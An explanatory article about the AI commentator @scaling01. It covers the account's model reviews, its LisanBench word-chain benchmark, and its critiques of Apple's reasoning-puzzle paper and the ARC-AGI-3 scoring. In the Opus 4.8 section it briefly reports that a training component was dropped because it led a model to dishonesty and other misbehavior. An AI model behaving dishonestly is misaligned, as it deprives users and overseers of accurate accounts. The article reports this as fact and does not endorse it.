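# Lisan al Gaib (@scaling01) on AI benchmarks, scaling and AGI timelines

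## The account, its reviews of new models and who quotes it

Lisan al Gaib is the display name of @scaling01, a pseudonymous account on the social network X that comments on artificial intelligence. Its author reviews new AI models, checks how other people's tests of them work, and publishes forecasts about the field. The author also built LisanBench, a test in which a model makes the longest chain of words it can, each differing from the last by one letter. The author has taken part in two public arguments about machine reasoning, over a 2025 paper from Apple and a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-3.

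The name comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where a desert people use it for a prophet they expect from another world. The X profile dates from August 2024. In one post the author reported being 33 followers short of 20,000, having had none nine months earlier. By June 2026 the account had about 46,200 followers, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and researchers at the main AI laboratories. The people who run a launch may therefore well see the author's complaints about it, although a follower count is weak evidence that anybody agrees with a post.

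The reviews use a few technical terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI models. Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Developers charge per million tokens, with a higher price for the text the model writes than for the text a customer sends in. A model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

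A reasoning model has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps are tokens, which take time to generate and which customers pay for. The computation used to produce an answer, rather than to train the model, is called test-time compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The match is loose, since OpenAI didn't release its first one, o1-preview, until that September. Test-time compute has made a benchmark score alone hard for reviewers to interpret, because two models can reach the same score while one writes several times as much text, which affects the customer's bill.

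### Reviews of new models

The reviews go back at least to December 2024, when OpenAI announced something new every working day under the banner "12 days of OpenAI". The author gave each of the first eight days a mark out of ten. The marks ranged from 2 to 6.5, with a mean of about 4.4, and the complaints were about missing benchmarks and weak demonstrations. The marks are mostly a matter of taste, but anyone can check whether an announcement includes benchmarks. A year later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, made a related complaint in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. OpenAI's official posts left out its competitors, so he had to collect the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models himself to make a comparison.

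That same December the author posted notes on the technical report for DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese laboratory. They covered the training cost, the architecture, how the developers extended the amount of text the model could take in at once, and the post-training. The architecture is a mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network runs for any given token. This is one reason such a model can be cheap to train for its size. The author read the report closely and summarized it without rating the model. The choice of subject looks good in hindsight because in late January 2025 DeepSeek's app reached the top of the US App Store, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and AINews, a daily newsletter on the field, reported that investors were worried about DeepSeek's efficiency.

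In January 2026 the author called OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then about a month old, smart but too slow and too expensive. Many people agreed that it was slow, including some who liked the model. In the reactions that Mowshowitz collected, the reviewer Matt Shumer called it "incredibly impressive, but too slow". One programmer was pleased to get 1,500 lines of pretty good code in a single pass but warned that it could take 40 minutes. Another user reported waiting almost 15 minutes on complex problems and getting no output.

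The complaint about expense is harder to settle. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, a rise of 40% over GPT-5.1 according to AINews. OpenAI replied that the model did more with each token, so a dollar bought better work than before. The ARC-AGI puzzle results lend some support to a version of this. The organisation behind the puzzles verified GPT-5.2's results, which showed an efficiency gain of roughly 390 times in one year. The model was therefore expensive compared with GPT-5.1, but far cheaper than similar puzzle-solving had been twelve months earlier. A customer choosing a model that week would care about the comparison with GPT-5.1, which also explains the author's complaint.

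A post on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gives more measurements. The copy in Backlist's *@scaling01* (2026), dated 30 May 2026, ranks the model at its "high" setting only fifth overall but describes the result as the cleanest and most reliable so far. The model came first for validity, stopped cleanly in 93.3% of cases, and never failed by getting the edit distance wrong. Edit distance is the number of letters that change between one word and the next, so these figures almost certainly come from LisanBench. By reporting reliability separately from rank, the post shows why a cautious user might pick this model over the four ranked above it.

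The clearest case of the author's interest in cost is Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released at the end of June 2026 as its new default mid-priced model. Latent Space's *Sonnet 5 today, and Fable 5 tomorrow* (2026) names the author among several critics who pointed out that Sonnet 5 could cost more per completed task than Opus 4.8, the bigger model it was supposed to undercut. On the price list this looks impossible, because Sonnet 5 was the cheaper model per token. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured the cost of whole tasks, however, and the figures Latent Space reproduces show where the money went:

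| Measure, at the standard price | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $3 input, $15 output |
| Average output per task | about 69,000 tokens, some 40% more than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Average cost per task | $2.29 |
| Cost compared with Sonnet 4.6 | about double |
| Cost compared with Opus 4.8 | about 15% higher |

At $15 per million, 69,000 output tokens cost about $1.04, less than half of the $2.29. Most of the rest is probably input. When a model works as an agent, taking one action after another towards a goal, the record of its earlier steps goes back in as input at every turn. On two of the firm's agent tests, Sonnet 5 took about three times as many turns as Sonnet 4.6. The software developer Simon Willison found that the new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, made English text about 1.4 times as expensive to process, while simplified Chinese cost roughly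 the same as before.

So the criticism was sound on those tests, but it depended on the price and the kind of work. Until the end of August, Anthropic charged $2 and $10 instead of $3 and $15, a third less on both sides. If the whole bill shrank in proportion, a task would have cost about $1.53, compared with about $2 for Opus 4.8 on the same figures. Sonnet 5 was therefore probably the cheaper of the two for its first two months, even by the critics' own measure. On coding work, the coding-tool company Cline reported that Sonnet 5 matched Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for less than half the cost. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, scored Sonnet 5 above Opus 4.8 on its own coding benchmark. Both companies were adding the model to their products and had some reason to favor it. Still, their results suggest that a programmer and a person with a broader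 mix of tasks could have reached opposite conclusions about which model was better value.

The author was still posting about new models in October 2026, on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and WeirdML, a benchmark that has models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. The author consistently looks at what matters to a buyer, such as what a model costs, how long it takes and how many tokens it uses, and notices when a developer has left out a comparison. The author often concedes a model's raw intelligence in passing, as with GPT-5.2.

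The drawback of reviewing models this way is that prices change. AINews reported that in 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4 Pro model permanent, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of a family of three, by 80%. A correct verdict that a model is too expensive can therefore become wrong within a few months, whereas a complaint about missing comparisons stays valid for longer.

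### How the posts travel

Many people read the author's views in other people's summaries. VentureBeat, a technology news site, has described the author as a "developer and AI evaluator", and the headline aggregator Techmeme has featured some of the author's posts. Newsletters use the posts most regularly. AINews summarizes discussions on Discord, Reddit and X every weekday and says that more than 150,000 engineers read it. Its index of issues tagged with the account runs from January 2025 to the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and covers most of the big model releases in between.

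The index is good evidence of the account's reach but poor evidence of its author's opinions. It lists "scaling01" under "Company", and the summary of xAI's Grok 4.5 puts the handle directly after xAI and the software firm Cursor, as if it were a third company in the deal. The bigger problem is that each entry summarizes a day's discussion in a paragraph and lists the handles above it, usually without saying who said what. In March 2025, for example, AINews quoted a user's complaint that GPT-4.5 was "unusable for coding". The entry lists six people's handles, including @scaling01 and that of Sam Altman, whose company made GPT-4.5. Several of the five besides Altman could have made the complaint, as could somebody whose handle isn't listed.

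The other handles in an entry sometimes help narrow down who said what. The entry on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions excitement about practical gains, skepticism that Google had aimed the model at benchmarks, and worries about an inconsistent rollout. Seven of its ten handles belong to Google executives and researchers, and two belong to organisations that rank models. The tenth is @scaling01, which is therefore a fairly likely source of the skepticism. But this is a guess from a list of names, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the account's review of Gemini.

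Results from LisanBench are easier to trace because the test has one owner. AINews reported that Claude Opus 4.5 led on it and that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked highly. Both times, the newsletter gave the result in the same sentence as one from a large public leaderboard where users vote on models' answers. Readers could not tell from those sentences that LisanBench is a word game run by one pseudonymous person.

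An AINews entry from December 2025, again tagged with the account, puts the cost of GPT-5.2 on agentic tasks at about $620 a run, well above Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The entry omits the name of the test and the number of tasks in a run, which a chart would normally show on its axes or in its title. Without these details, readers can't judge whether $620 is reasonable and are left only with the impression that the model was expensive.

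Latent Space, which has since taken in AINews as a section, does better. Its issue on Sonnet 5 drew on 544 X accounts, attached handles to individual claims, and separated what the evidence supported from rumour and opinion. It mentions @scaling01 six times. Two of the mentions link to posts where the author was quick to spot the model in Anthropic's products before or during the launch. Others link to reactions, including disappointment that Anthropic had not brought back its stronger Fable 5 model on the same day. The newsletter called the cost-per-task argument the most technically grounded of the criticisms. It also listed the author first among three people behind claims that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Sonnet 5 or held it just below Opus, and labelled these claims as speculation that nothing in the official materials supported.

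That seems the right way to handle a source like this one. Within a day or so, the same person had relayed a cost finding that anyone could check against published prices and, going by the order of the handles, a theory about Anthropic's motives that nobody outside the company could check. Being right about the cost is not evidence for the theory. Latent Space did leave out a caveat, though. Its list of benchmark results says that the $2.29 figure assumes standard prices, but the line that names the author does not. Anyone who copied only that line would have passed on a claim that the launch discount probably reversed.

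Backlist, a project by Surya Dantuluri, preserves only part of the Opus 4.8 post. Its copy says that Opus 4.8 edges out GPT-5.5 on reasoning efficiency and cost-efficiency, then cuts off after the word "but", so it omits what was evidently a reservation about the comparison. According to a note beneath another user's entry, *Just imagine* (Melvyn, 2026), the site reads Dantuluri's own X timeline, has a language model score every post for substance while ignoring likes and shares, and publishes the day's best. The Opus 4.8 post scored 84.0, and @scaling01 made the front page five times in 30 days. This is some recognition, though it comes from one person's feed and an automatic judge.

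## LisanBench, the account's own benchmark

The measures in the Opus 4.8 post, such as validity and clean stops, come from a word game. A model gets a starting word and builds a chain from it. Each word it adds must be in the benchmark's English dictionary, be exactly one edit away from the previous word, and not have appeared earlier in the chain. An edit means inserting, deleting, or substituting one letter.

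One of the starting words is *hat*. A legal first move is *hath*, the old form of "has", which adds one letter. Going straight from *hat* to *hatch* would be illegal because that adds two letters, but *hatch* is legal from *hath*. The next move could be *thatch*, which adds a *t* to the front of *hatch*. In an everyday vocabulary, however, the only word one edit from *thatch* is *hatch*, which the chain has already used, so the chain would end after three moves. *Match* is also legal from *hatch*, and it leads to *march*, *marsh* and many other words. A model might get one more move from *thatch* by using the rarer word *thatchy*, if the dictionary includes it, but would then very probably be stuck.

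### The word graph

The dictionary forms a graph in which each word is a point and a line joins any two words that are one edit apart. A chain is a path along these lines that never visits the same point twice.

The dictionary has 370,105 words, but the largest connected part of the graph contains only 108,448 of them, about 29%. The remaining 261,657 are isolated or in smaller groups, and a chain that starts in the largest part can never reach them. A chain there can have at most 108,447 moves, and the true maximum must be lower because a word with a single neighbour can only come at the beginning or end of a chain. No known method finds the longest path in a large graph quickly in every case. A short program can check a path by looking up each word, comparing it with the one before and searching for repeats, so the author needs neither human markers nor a second language model as judge.

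The LisanBench website gives *hat* as an example of a word in a dense part of the graph and *countries* as one in a sparse part. *Hat* connects to *cat*, *hot*, *ham*, *at*, *that* and dozens of other words. From *countries*, the obvious move is to delete the *r* and get *counties*, since the singular *country* is three edits away. *Counties* leads to *bounties*, but after that there are few options again. A careless move near *countries* can therefore end the chain almost at once, while one near *hat* does little harm because another exit is usually close by. Each word used is also removed from the graph, so even a dense region gets sparser as a chain passes through it.

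### From ten starting words to fifty

LisanBench draws heavily on two earlier tests. AidanBench gives a model an open-ended question and keeps requesting new answers until the model repeats itself or stops making sense. SOLO-Bench has a model write a long list of sentences without using any word twice, which a script can verify. LisanBench combines AidanBench's open-endedness with SOLO-Bench's mechanical checking.

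In the first version of LisanBench, from May 2025, a model's score was the total length of its longest valid chains from 10 starting words. Lisan al Gaib ran 57 models for about $50 in total. The low cost matters for an individual who wants to test new models soon after release, and few reasoning benchmarks are nearly as cheap.

OpenAI's o3 finished first in that run. It used 30,000 to 40,000 reasoning tokens on each starting word, or 300,000 to 400,000 for the whole set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 beat it on three of the ten words with about a third of the tokens, so some of o3's lead probably came from reasoning longer. Google's Gemini models made errors and continued anyway. Because only a valid chain counts, an early error can waste a lot of correct work, and a more forgiving scoring rule might have ranked the Gemini models higher.

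The 2026 website describes a bigger test, in which each model starts from 50 words and gets three attempts at each, for a total of 150 chains. The main score is called "Average Path Length", which is slightly misleading because the site's scoring code averages only the three attempts at each word, then adds up the results for all 50 words. A model that made 100 moves from every word would therefore score 5,000 rather than 100. The scoring rules include no human results for comparison, so the score shows how models rank against each other and little else.

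The LisanBench site also describes the score as the number of valid words in a chain, rather than the number of moves between them. *Hat*, *hath*, *hatch*, *match* is four words but three moves. If the starting word counts, the two definitions differ by up to 50 points over the full set. That difference is negligible for a model with chains hundreds of words long, but it could change the order of the weakest models, whose chains end after a few words.

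Adding up lengths also gives dense starting words most of the influence. Suppose a model makes 1,000 moves from *hat* and 10 from *countries*. Getting 1% further from *hat* would add 10 points, while getting 50% further from *countries*, a much more impressive improvement, would add 5. The site therefore reports a second, difficulty-weighted score, in which each move counts for

weight = (1 / branching factor) × rarity

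The branching factor is the number of legal next moves, and rarity is higher for words that are less frequent in English. The site's description doesn't give the scale for rarity, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model is at a word with 40 legal continuations and picks a common one with a rarity of 1. The move scores 1/40 × 1 = 0.025. If it later picks a word with a rarity of 5 from only two legal continuations, that move scores 1/2 × 5 = 2.5, which is 100 times as much.

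This rewards escapes from words like *countries*, as the author intended, but it also gives the first factor its maximum of 1 when a word has exactly one legal continuation. The model then has no choice to make and only needs to know the next word. The planning happened earlier, at a word with many continuations, where the right choice added almost nothing to the score. The author writes on the site that models which get through sparse regions show "stronger strategic planning". That is reasonable for a long sparse stretch, because a model that entered one without a way out would soon stop, but for individual moves the weighted score looks more like a test of vocabulary.

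o3 once led the ranking, and Claude Opus 4.5 later held first place. In May 2026, Opus 4.8 came fifth, behind both its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5. BenchLM, a website that collects benchmark results, ranks Opus 4.8 sixth on the difficulty-weighted score. The 93.3% clean-stop rate in the post that Backlist preserved corresponds to 140 of the 150 chains.

### Does it measure planning and persistence?

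The author names five abilities behind a good score: following rules, knowing words, planning, recalling which words the chain has already used, and persistence, which the site also calls stamina. The author argues that these compound, so a weakness in any one quickly shows. That is plausible, but it means a low score could have any of five causes. The site's breakdown of failures helps identify some of them. A wrong edit distance points to rule-following, a repeated word to recall, and an invented word to vocabulary or spelling. Planning and persistence are harder to isolate, though they would matter most for long tasks.

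The game has no target word, and in a dense region almost any unused neighbour will do, so a long chain doesn't require much planning. Someone could test how much it requires by comparing two programs that have the full dictionary, one that picks a legal word at random each time and one that looks a few moves ahead. If the random program beat most of the models, their weak point would be vocabulary and recall. A big gap between the two programs would show that planning helps, and the models' scores could then be compared with theirs.

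On the site, the author also suggests a control that shows the model every valid next move at each step and tests whether it chooses well. This would remove most of the vocabulary and spelling from the task. *LLM WikiRace*, a benchmark in which models navigate a graph of real-world knowledge, gives an idea of what separating knowledge from planning can reveal. It found that world knowledge was necessary but helped only up to a point, after which planning and long-horizon reasoning decided the result. Models did better than people on the easy level, but Gemini 3, the best model on the hard level, won only 23% of its games there. Even the strongest models often looped after a failure instead of finding a new route. These findings make it more believable that navigating a graph can test planning, but they don't transfer directly to LisanBench, because a WikiRace game has a set destination and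 a word chain can go anywhere.

Some of the site's charts also bear on the question. One tracks how far each new word is from the previous 20, which separates models that stay among similar words from models that move on to different ones. Another counts what the author calls bridges, each an insertion followed by a substitution and a deletion. A model can go from *hat* directly to *bat*, or it can go through *heat* and *beat* first and add three words to its chain instead of one. A model that regularly takes the longer route has at least a method for extending its chains, though it may have learned the pattern without looking ahead.

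Lisan al Gaib defines persistence as continuing until no valid moves remain. More than 100,000 words are connected to a starting word like *hat*, so a model that stops without an error has most likely given up or reached a dead end long before using them all. Opus 4.8 stopped without an error 140 times, which is consistent with a cautious model that quits while its chain is still valid. That habit might be better for an office task, but it lowers the main score.

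LisanBench also has a technical ceiling because every model has an output limit, the largest number of tokens it may produce in one answer, including its reasoning. If each word and its separator took three tokens and the limit were 64,000, even a model that did no reasoning could write only about 21,000 words. The author argues for an open-ended task because many benchmarks saturate within months, while here "strong models can just keep scaling". They can do so only up to the output limit, beyond which the test would measure a product setting. Comparing models at the same token budget, with the same instruction to continue, would measure persistence more cleanly.

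The author has conceded two weaknesses. The first was that the benchmark used only ten starting words. Moving to 50 words and three attempts largely fixes this, although a chain that escapes from a hard starting word can still end up among the same short, well-connected words as all the other chains. The second is tokenization, which adding starting words doesn't fix. Changing one letter of a word can change all of its tokens, so two models that plan equally well could score differently because their tokenizers split words differently.

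BenchLM lists LisanBench but gives it no weight in its ranking because the results depend on English vocabulary and on which variant of a model someone ran. That seems right for a general ranking. A model trained mainly on Chinese could be an excellent programmer and still run out of English words spelled similarly to *countries*.

The author also describes the test as "difficult to game". It has no answer key to memorise, and new starting words are easy to add. But the code and data are on GitHub, and a developer could write a program to generate millions of valid chains and train a model on them. The best protection is probably that developers don't market their models on their ability to make word chains.

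### Would a high score predict useful work?

The author's boldest claim is that LisanBench is "better aligned with real-world usefulness" than benchmarks a developer can optimise with narrow tricks. Opus 4.8 offers a small test of this, because other people compared it with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both beat it at LisanBench's word chains. The results conflict. DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reverses the LisanBench order, with Opus 4.8 scoring 69% on GDPval-AA, an evaluation of office-type knowledge work, against 63% for both rivals. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) agrees with LisanBench, reporting that Opus 4.8 did much worse than either rival on Vending Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period.

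Opus 4.8's poor result at running a business could come from a change in training rather than any loss of ability to plan or sustain long tasks. Anthropic left out a part of the previous model's training that covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents, after finding that it contributed to dishonesty and other misbehavior. The effort settings also differ, since the GDPval-AA result is for Opus 4.8 at "max" and the LisanBench rank is for "high". The results are therefore weak evidence that word chains predict performance on long tasks but not on shorter ones.

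Three models are too few to show whether LisanBench predicts performance on real work. A convincing test would need several dozen, each run at the same setting in the word game and in that work. It would also have to control for general ability, because newer and larger models tend to improve at nearly everything, which is enough to make almost any two benchmarks correlate. It would support LisanBench if, among models with similar overall scores, the ones with longer chains finished more multi-hour tasks. Confirming a more specific prediction would be better still, for instance that models which repeat words in a chain also repeat failed steps when they work as agents. The 57 models in the 2025 run would be enough for a first attempt if somebody had results for the same models on real work.

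## Two disputes over tests of machine reasoning

LisanBench has no human baseline, and a model's output limit caps its score. The author has criticized other people's benchmarks for similar problems. The first dispute, in June 2025, was about output limits in a set of puzzles from Apple. The second, in March 2026, was about which humans a model has to match in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games without instructions.

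### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present. The other two were Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces swap sides, and Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

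The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, DeepSeek's R1 and its non-reasoning relative V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero, and near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although most of their token budget was unused. The Apple team took this as a sign that test-time compute has a limit that a bigger token budget won't remove.

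VentureBeat counted @scaling01 among the paper's most vocal critics. The author's main objection starts from the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution. Before the largest disk can move, the player has to shift all the others out of the way, and afterwards has to stack them on top of it again. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks need at least 2^N − 1 moves. In Apple's answer format a move takes about 10 tokens, which means the largest tower a model can finish within an output limit of L tokens is

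N = log₂(L/10 + 1), rounded down.

The author considered output limits of 64,000, 100,000 and 128,000 tokens, which allow at most 12, 13 and 13 disks respectively. The author wrote that every model would score zero with more disks "simply because they cannot output that much!"

The second point was that Apple counted a solution as wrong after a single bad move, so even a model that gets 99.99% of its moves right will eventually fail as the tower grows.

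| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no error at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 90.3% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 66.4% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 44.1% |
| 14 | 16,383 | 163,830 | 19.4% |

Lisan al Gaib was right about the biggest towers. Shojaee and colleagues gave Claude and the DeepSeek models 64,000 tokens each. Because of this criticism, they dropped every tower above 12 disks in a revised version of the paper. Even 12 disks is a high limit, since writing out the answer leaves only about 23,000 tokens for reasoning.

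But the models were already failing at around 8 disks, where the whole solution uses 4% of a 64,000-token budget. The small error rate the author assumed doesn't explain this either. R1 solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. At a constant error rate, that means a mistake about once in 150 moves, more than 60 times as often as the author assumed. The error rate doesn't seem to be constant anyway. Claude typically got past move 100 with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk, the first mistake would come at about the same place in both.

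Apple's team also ran R1 at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. R1 still collapsed at 8 disks. This rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, though the most likely token can still be the wrong one.

A better defense of the models came from the author's own attempt to replicate the experiment. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, cites it for an answer in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A model that cuts its answer short may well know how to finish it, which could partly explain why token use fell on large puzzles. But it can't fully explain the failures, because with 8 disks the first wrong move in Apple's tests typically came around move 40 or 50, and a wrong move is different from stopping early.

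#### Splitting the task

If length were the only problem, asking for a few moves at a time should fix it. The author tried this with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and got worse results. VentureBeat quoted the explanation, "The LLM needs the history and a grand strategy", and took it to mean that the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was too small. That seems unlikely for a solution of 2,550 tokens.

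The point about history is more plausible. One easy way to solve Tower of Hanoi is to move the smallest disk every second turn, always around the pegs in the same direction, and on the other turns to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. This requires knowing the last move. A model that sees only the current position has to work out whether to move the smallest disk next, and a wrong guess can undo the previous move.

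Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, ran a similar test on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for the next few moves. The model still failed consistently from around 8 disks, and the researchers concluded that output limits only partly explained the failures. They are probably right, but their test is weaker than it looks because it removed the history of earlier moves as well as the need for a long answer, and Lisan al Gaib had already blamed missing history for bad results.

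In their second experiment, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory of the game. They did even worse, struggling from 4 disks, and in most trials they made legal moves back and forth without getting anywhere. So a record of earlier moves wasn't enough, which leaves the "grand strategy". Sticking to a strategy over many moves is a large part of what people mean by planning, so if the models couldn't do that, the author's explanation is closer to Apple's than it first appears.

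Apple's team had also put a step-by-step algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. I think this is the hardest result for the author's side to explain, since the model had the method and its own earlier moves in front of it. Some doubt remains because the algorithm was recursive, so a model following it had to keep track of several unfinished subproblems. The alternating method needs much less bookkeeping and would have been a fairer test of whether a model can follow instructions.

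### Marcus, River Crossing and a joke

That result mattered most to Gary Marcus, a scientist who has argued since 1998 that neural networks break down outside the range of their training data. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus noted that Claude solved fewer than 80% of 7-disk puzzles and almost no 8-disk ones. He found this embarrassing for a billion-dollar system, because Herb Simon solved the puzzle with AI in 1957 and anybody can find code for it online. He conceded that many people also fail with 8 disks, an objection he credited to an anonymous X account that he didn't name. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and that people fail because they lack memory, which computers have plenty of.

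This is reasonable to want from a machine, but it changes the question from whether models reason to whether people can rely on them. By that standard, a model that writes a program to solve the puzzle should also pass. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that standard solutions are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of planning. They have a point, so the program test can't settle the dispute for either side. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the paper got more attention than it deserved and cared only whether the models were useful.

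The criticism of River Crossing was more damaging to Apple. Lawsen noticed that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. The revised paper leaves those cases out. Apple's team replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. This is a good reply because neither output limits nor a tiny error rate can explain a failure over 11 moves.

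However, it may reflect those particular models more than reasoning models in general. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the small cases easily and could also take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. Moving 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the model can repeat a simple routine: two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back. Still, the model kept this up for 197 crossings but went wrong in a 255-move Tower of Hanoi, so length alone was not the obstacle. This supports another of the author's objections, that Tower of Hanoi isn't harder than the other puzzles just because it takes more moves.

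Lawsen meant his paper as a joke, but VentureBeat presented it as a serious rebuttal, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues described him as leading the defense. He credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, and an early version got the token arithmetic wrong. The paper's observation about River Crossing was still correct. But it is poor independent support for @scaling01 on output limits, because Lawsen took the quotation about stopping early from that account and followed its token analysis in a draft.

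### ARC-AGI-3 and the second-best human

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded. It has 135 multi-level games played on a grid of colored cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported launch scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok 4.20. The Foundation said humans could solve every game.

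Those two claims use different measures. A game counts as solvable if at least two people finished it, but a model's score depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (human baseline actions / model actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score. Later levels carry more weight, and in a five-level game the last level is worth five times as much as the first. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%.

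The author's objections survive in a Hacker News discussion that lairv, in *ARC-AGI-3*, started. Another user, Tiberium, pasted them there and said they came directly from the X posts with minimal editing. The main one was that the Foundation compared models with a very good player and the public with no one. To show how much this mattered, the author estimated the score of a median person who solves 60% of levels and takes 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player:

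0.6 × (1/1.5)² = 26.7%

A weak player who solved 30% of levels with three times as many actions would get about 3%. The author admitted that the 60% was rough. It came from the Foundation's statement that about six in ten people could solve a typical level, which isn't the same as the median person solving six levels in ten.

The Foundation later published data that can be used to check the 60%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Of these, 145 (42%) reached the end, but people who didn't finish often solved several levels. For the five games with exactly ten attempts, the table gives everyone's progress, and the average player earned about 67% of the level weight. The author's 60% was therefore a fair guess for the public games, but may be too high for the private ones, which are harder.

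Chollet replied in the same Hacker News thread. He wrote that the score was squared to discount brute force and that this followed a standard measure from robot navigation. The roughly 500 testers were ordinary people in San Francisco, many of them unemployed or underemployed, who received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. He also argued that the second-best player was far from optimal and that most Hacker News readers would do much better. His reply answers the suggestion that the testers were puzzle enthusiasts, but not the complaint about the baseline, because the second-best of ten ordinary people is still better than most ordinary people.

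### The April change

In April 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. It gave two reasons, both based on nearly a million scorecards from the public games. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by a single efficient run depended partly on luck. Under the old cap, someone could also beat the baseline comfortably on almost every level and still finish below 100% because of one poor level. ARC Prize's explanation did not mention @scaling01 or suggest that @scaling01's posts prompted the change.

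The new baseline is a smaller concession than it sounds. It is the median among people who completed the level. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that this means third place when four or five people completed it. The standard on hard levels, which count most, therefore dropped by only one place. A median person who fails some levels will still score below 100%.

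ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI, which is hard to reconcile with the author's estimate. If the median player took 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best, making that player the baseline should have raised the median person's score from 26.7% to around 60%. The gap between the players may have been much smaller, in which case the original estimate was too low, or the half point may be an average that includes many scorecards near zero. The Foundation has published step-by-step replays of the 342 attempts, so somebody could calculate what a typical person would score under each rule.

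### The action cap and the bare prompt

The author also objected that the Foundation stops a model after it uses five times as many actions as a human on a level. Chollet replied that the cutoff saves money and makes almost no difference. A model that takes five times the baseline earns only 4% for the level, so one that needs even longer has little left to gain there. But levels come in order, so a model stopped on the second can't try the third, and in a five-level game the last three levels hold 80% of the weight. The cutoff is harmless only if a model that is slow on one level would also do badly on the later ones. That was probably true of the models at launch, which scored below 1%, but it isn't necessarily true of every model.

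The complaint about the prompt has held up better. Models got a few sentences telling them that they were playing a game and should win. They got no harness, which is software around a model that manages its memory, tools and instructions. Chollet argued, "If it's AGI, it doesn't need human intervention to adapt to a new task." The Foundation had some evidence for leaving harnesses out. Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1% on a version of one game with a harness built at Duke University, but on another it scored zero with or without the harness. A score achieved with a harness like that partly measures how well the harness's designers understood particular games.

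A harness doesn't have to be specific to a game, though. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two general setups. With the standard setup, which let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7%. With the other, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations, it reached 99.9%. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The author was right that a minimal setup can hide a great deal of what a model can do. But these results don't show that Opus 4.6 would have done well in March with better memory, and Chollet was right that a good enough model would need no help designed for these games. ARC Prize now reports the two setups separately.

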